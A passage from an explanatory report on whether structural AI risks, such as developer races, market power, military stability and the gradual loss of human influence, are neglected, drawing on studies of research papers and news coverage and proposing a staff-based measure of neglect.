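Even a perfect count of these lists would measure effort poorly, because adding arms races to a list takes far less work than negotiating a treaty. The database also does not record how likely or severe each risk is. A single researcher coded each risk, with some discussion among the team, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

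### Research papers and news coverage

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. It covers 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers. All the papers were available by July 2025.

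The ethics papers mostly concern bias, unfairness and other harm to people from systems in use. They also cover working conditions and the environment much more than the safety papers do. The safety papers mostly concern technical matters, such as whether a model can withstand an attack or behave well in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers in both fields discuss weak governance, but those in ethics tend to focus on who is accountable for harm, and those in safety on how to keep systems reliable.

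The two fields rarely engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no substantial engagement with the other field in 95.4 per cent of the papers. Those papers do not necessarily ignore structural risks, but the separation may make such risks harder to study, because a race between developers can lead to both unsafe models and worse working conditions, and few researchers would look at both.

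Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the other 163 papers more closely. About two dozen of them, between 14 and 16 per cent of each of three groups, discussed how races make safety a problem that developers or states have to solve together. Only six discussed whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe in combination, while about three-quarters discussed what evidence is needed for claims about safety. An AI model identified these themes, and the researchers did not compare its work with an independent judgement. They also did not look for the themes outside these 163 papers, so many more papers may discuss races.

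News outlets pay more attention to economic harm than to existential risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to find 16,312 articles describing negative effects of AI in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About half of the articles covered what the researchers called societal risks, a category that includes economic risks. About a quarter covered economic risks, and only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks.

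The "societal" category includes deception and election interference as well as structural risks. Two of the researchers classified a random sample of 1,060 summaries of harm by hand, in more detail. The table shows some of their categories.

| Category | Number of summaries | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 140 | 13.2% |
| Deception and manipulation | 100 | 9.4% |
| Privacy | 72 | 6.8% |
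| AI governance | 65 | 6.1% |
| Existential | 38 | 3.6% |
| Structure and power | 22 | 2.1% |

The economic category covers the labour market, finance and trading, so at least some structural harm gets a lot of coverage. Harm related to structure and power gets much less. The AI model correctly identified only about 6 of these 22 summaries, so Allaham and colleagues left the category out of their main results.

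The sample excludes articles behind paywalls, and about 43 per cent of the articles collected came from the United States. The sample also ends almost two years before the main debate about pacing AI development, so coverage of races may have grown a good deal since.

### Work under other names

The main objection to the claim that structural risks are neglected is that many people study them under other names. Economists might study them as automation, competition lawyers as market power, and military analysts as strategic stability.

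A count based on the repository can miss this work because of how its documents were selected. The database search required words such as "risk" or "harm" together with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review". The researchers wanted general classifications, so they also excluded documents about only one kind of risk or one industry. A study of how AI affects translators' wages, for example, would not have qualified.

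Work on structural risks is easy to find under other names. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about their investments and partnerships. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and data processing were making nuclear forces easier to locate, two years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a similar danger to illustrate structural risk.

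Even people interested in structural risk can overlook related work. One reply to Justin's post recommended research on the "metacrisis", an attempt to find patterns behind several global problems, including traps that nobody can escape alone. The commenter was also working with ALLFED, an organisation that prepares for global disasters, on a model of how dependence on digital systems could lead to a catastrophe. The model did not yet include the role of AI.

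Research relevant to structural risks but published under other names often applies only partly to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo's method of comparing places with more and fewer robots could help an economist study AI, but their estimate cannot show how fast AI will replace accountants. Research on old arms races may be little help in checking what software a rival is training. Counting only "AI risk" papers therefore understates the work on structural risks, but counting every paper on wages or deterrence would overstate it.

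Structural risk also received public attention in 2026, through calls to pace AI development that rest on a structural argument. But some of the practical work still had to be done, since the employees who signed the July letter were asking for tools that did not yet exist.

### Which structural risks look neglected

Unemployment and falling wages do not look neglected in research or the news. Economists have data and established methods for studying them. Neglect is more plausible in law. Many countries have retraining schemes and unemployment benefits, but these may be too small if AI replaces workers quickly.

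Market power is probably the least neglected structural risk in law, because competition authorities already have staff, budgets and the power to challenge mergers. They may still act too slowly or lose in court. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped its chapter on market concentration in 2026, so writers on AI risk may be paying less attention to it, but this matters less if another profession is addressing the problem.

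It is harder to judge whether military stability is neglected. Scholars have studied arms races and first strikes for decades, but governments keep much of the evidence about their own AI secret. A defence ministry may have a large team working on these risks without publishing anything. The legal gap is clearer, because the main AI laws exempt military uses and no treaty limits AI that helps a state find submarines.

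Races between AI developers are no longer neglected in public debate, but detailed work on how to stop them seems to be missing. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the papers that discuss races largely agree that competition undermines safety, and disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. A reliable way to check whether a rival has stopped training a model would therefore probably add more than another paper warning about the race.

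The gradual loss of human influence is the structural risk most likely to be neglected. Economists study how AI affects jobs and political scientists study elections, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on how changes in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. No profession or public authority is clearly responsible for all three together. The small share of news about structure and power fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because the category covers more than loss of influence. The risk might deserve little effort, however, if critics are right that people would notice and correct the problem.

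### How to measure neglect

None of the three studies counted staff or money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding may be a main cause of conflict between the two fields, but did not measure it. A better test of neglect would count the people working to reduce each risk, whatever they call it, and compare that number with the expected harm.

Suppose that 5,000 people work on a risk with an expected harm of £50 billion, while 50 people work on another with an expected harm of £5 billion. These figures are invented. The expected harm per person is:

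£50 billion ÷ 5,000 = £10 million

£5 billion ÷ 50 = £100 million

The smaller risk is more neglected relative to its size. But if only 100 of the 5,000 people working on the larger risk describe their work as "AI risk", a survey that counts only those 100 would put the larger risk at £500 million per person and wrongly rank it as more neglected.

To measure whether structural risks are neglected, a survey would have to include competition authorities, labour ministries, defence institutes and university departments as well as AI companies and safety organisations. It should count working time, so that an economist who spends one day a week on AI counts as a fifth of a person. It should also separate people who study a risk from those who can act on it, such as inspectors and treaty negotiators. Funding would be a useful check, but salaries and computing costs differ so much that a million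 pounds could pay for a large team of historians or one short experiment on an AI model.

People would find it much harder to agree on the expected harm than on the number of staff. Two reasonable people's estimates of the harm from the loss of human influence might differ by a factor of a hundred. A staff count could still help both of them judge whether the risk is neglected. Suppose a critic thought such a catastrophe perhaps a tenth as likely as one from misaligned AI. If the two would be equally bad and an extra person would help equally with either, the critic should want about a tenth as many people working on the loss of human influence. If a survey found 2,000 people working on misalignment, that would be about 200 people, so even this critic would have to call the risk neglected if the survey found only 20.
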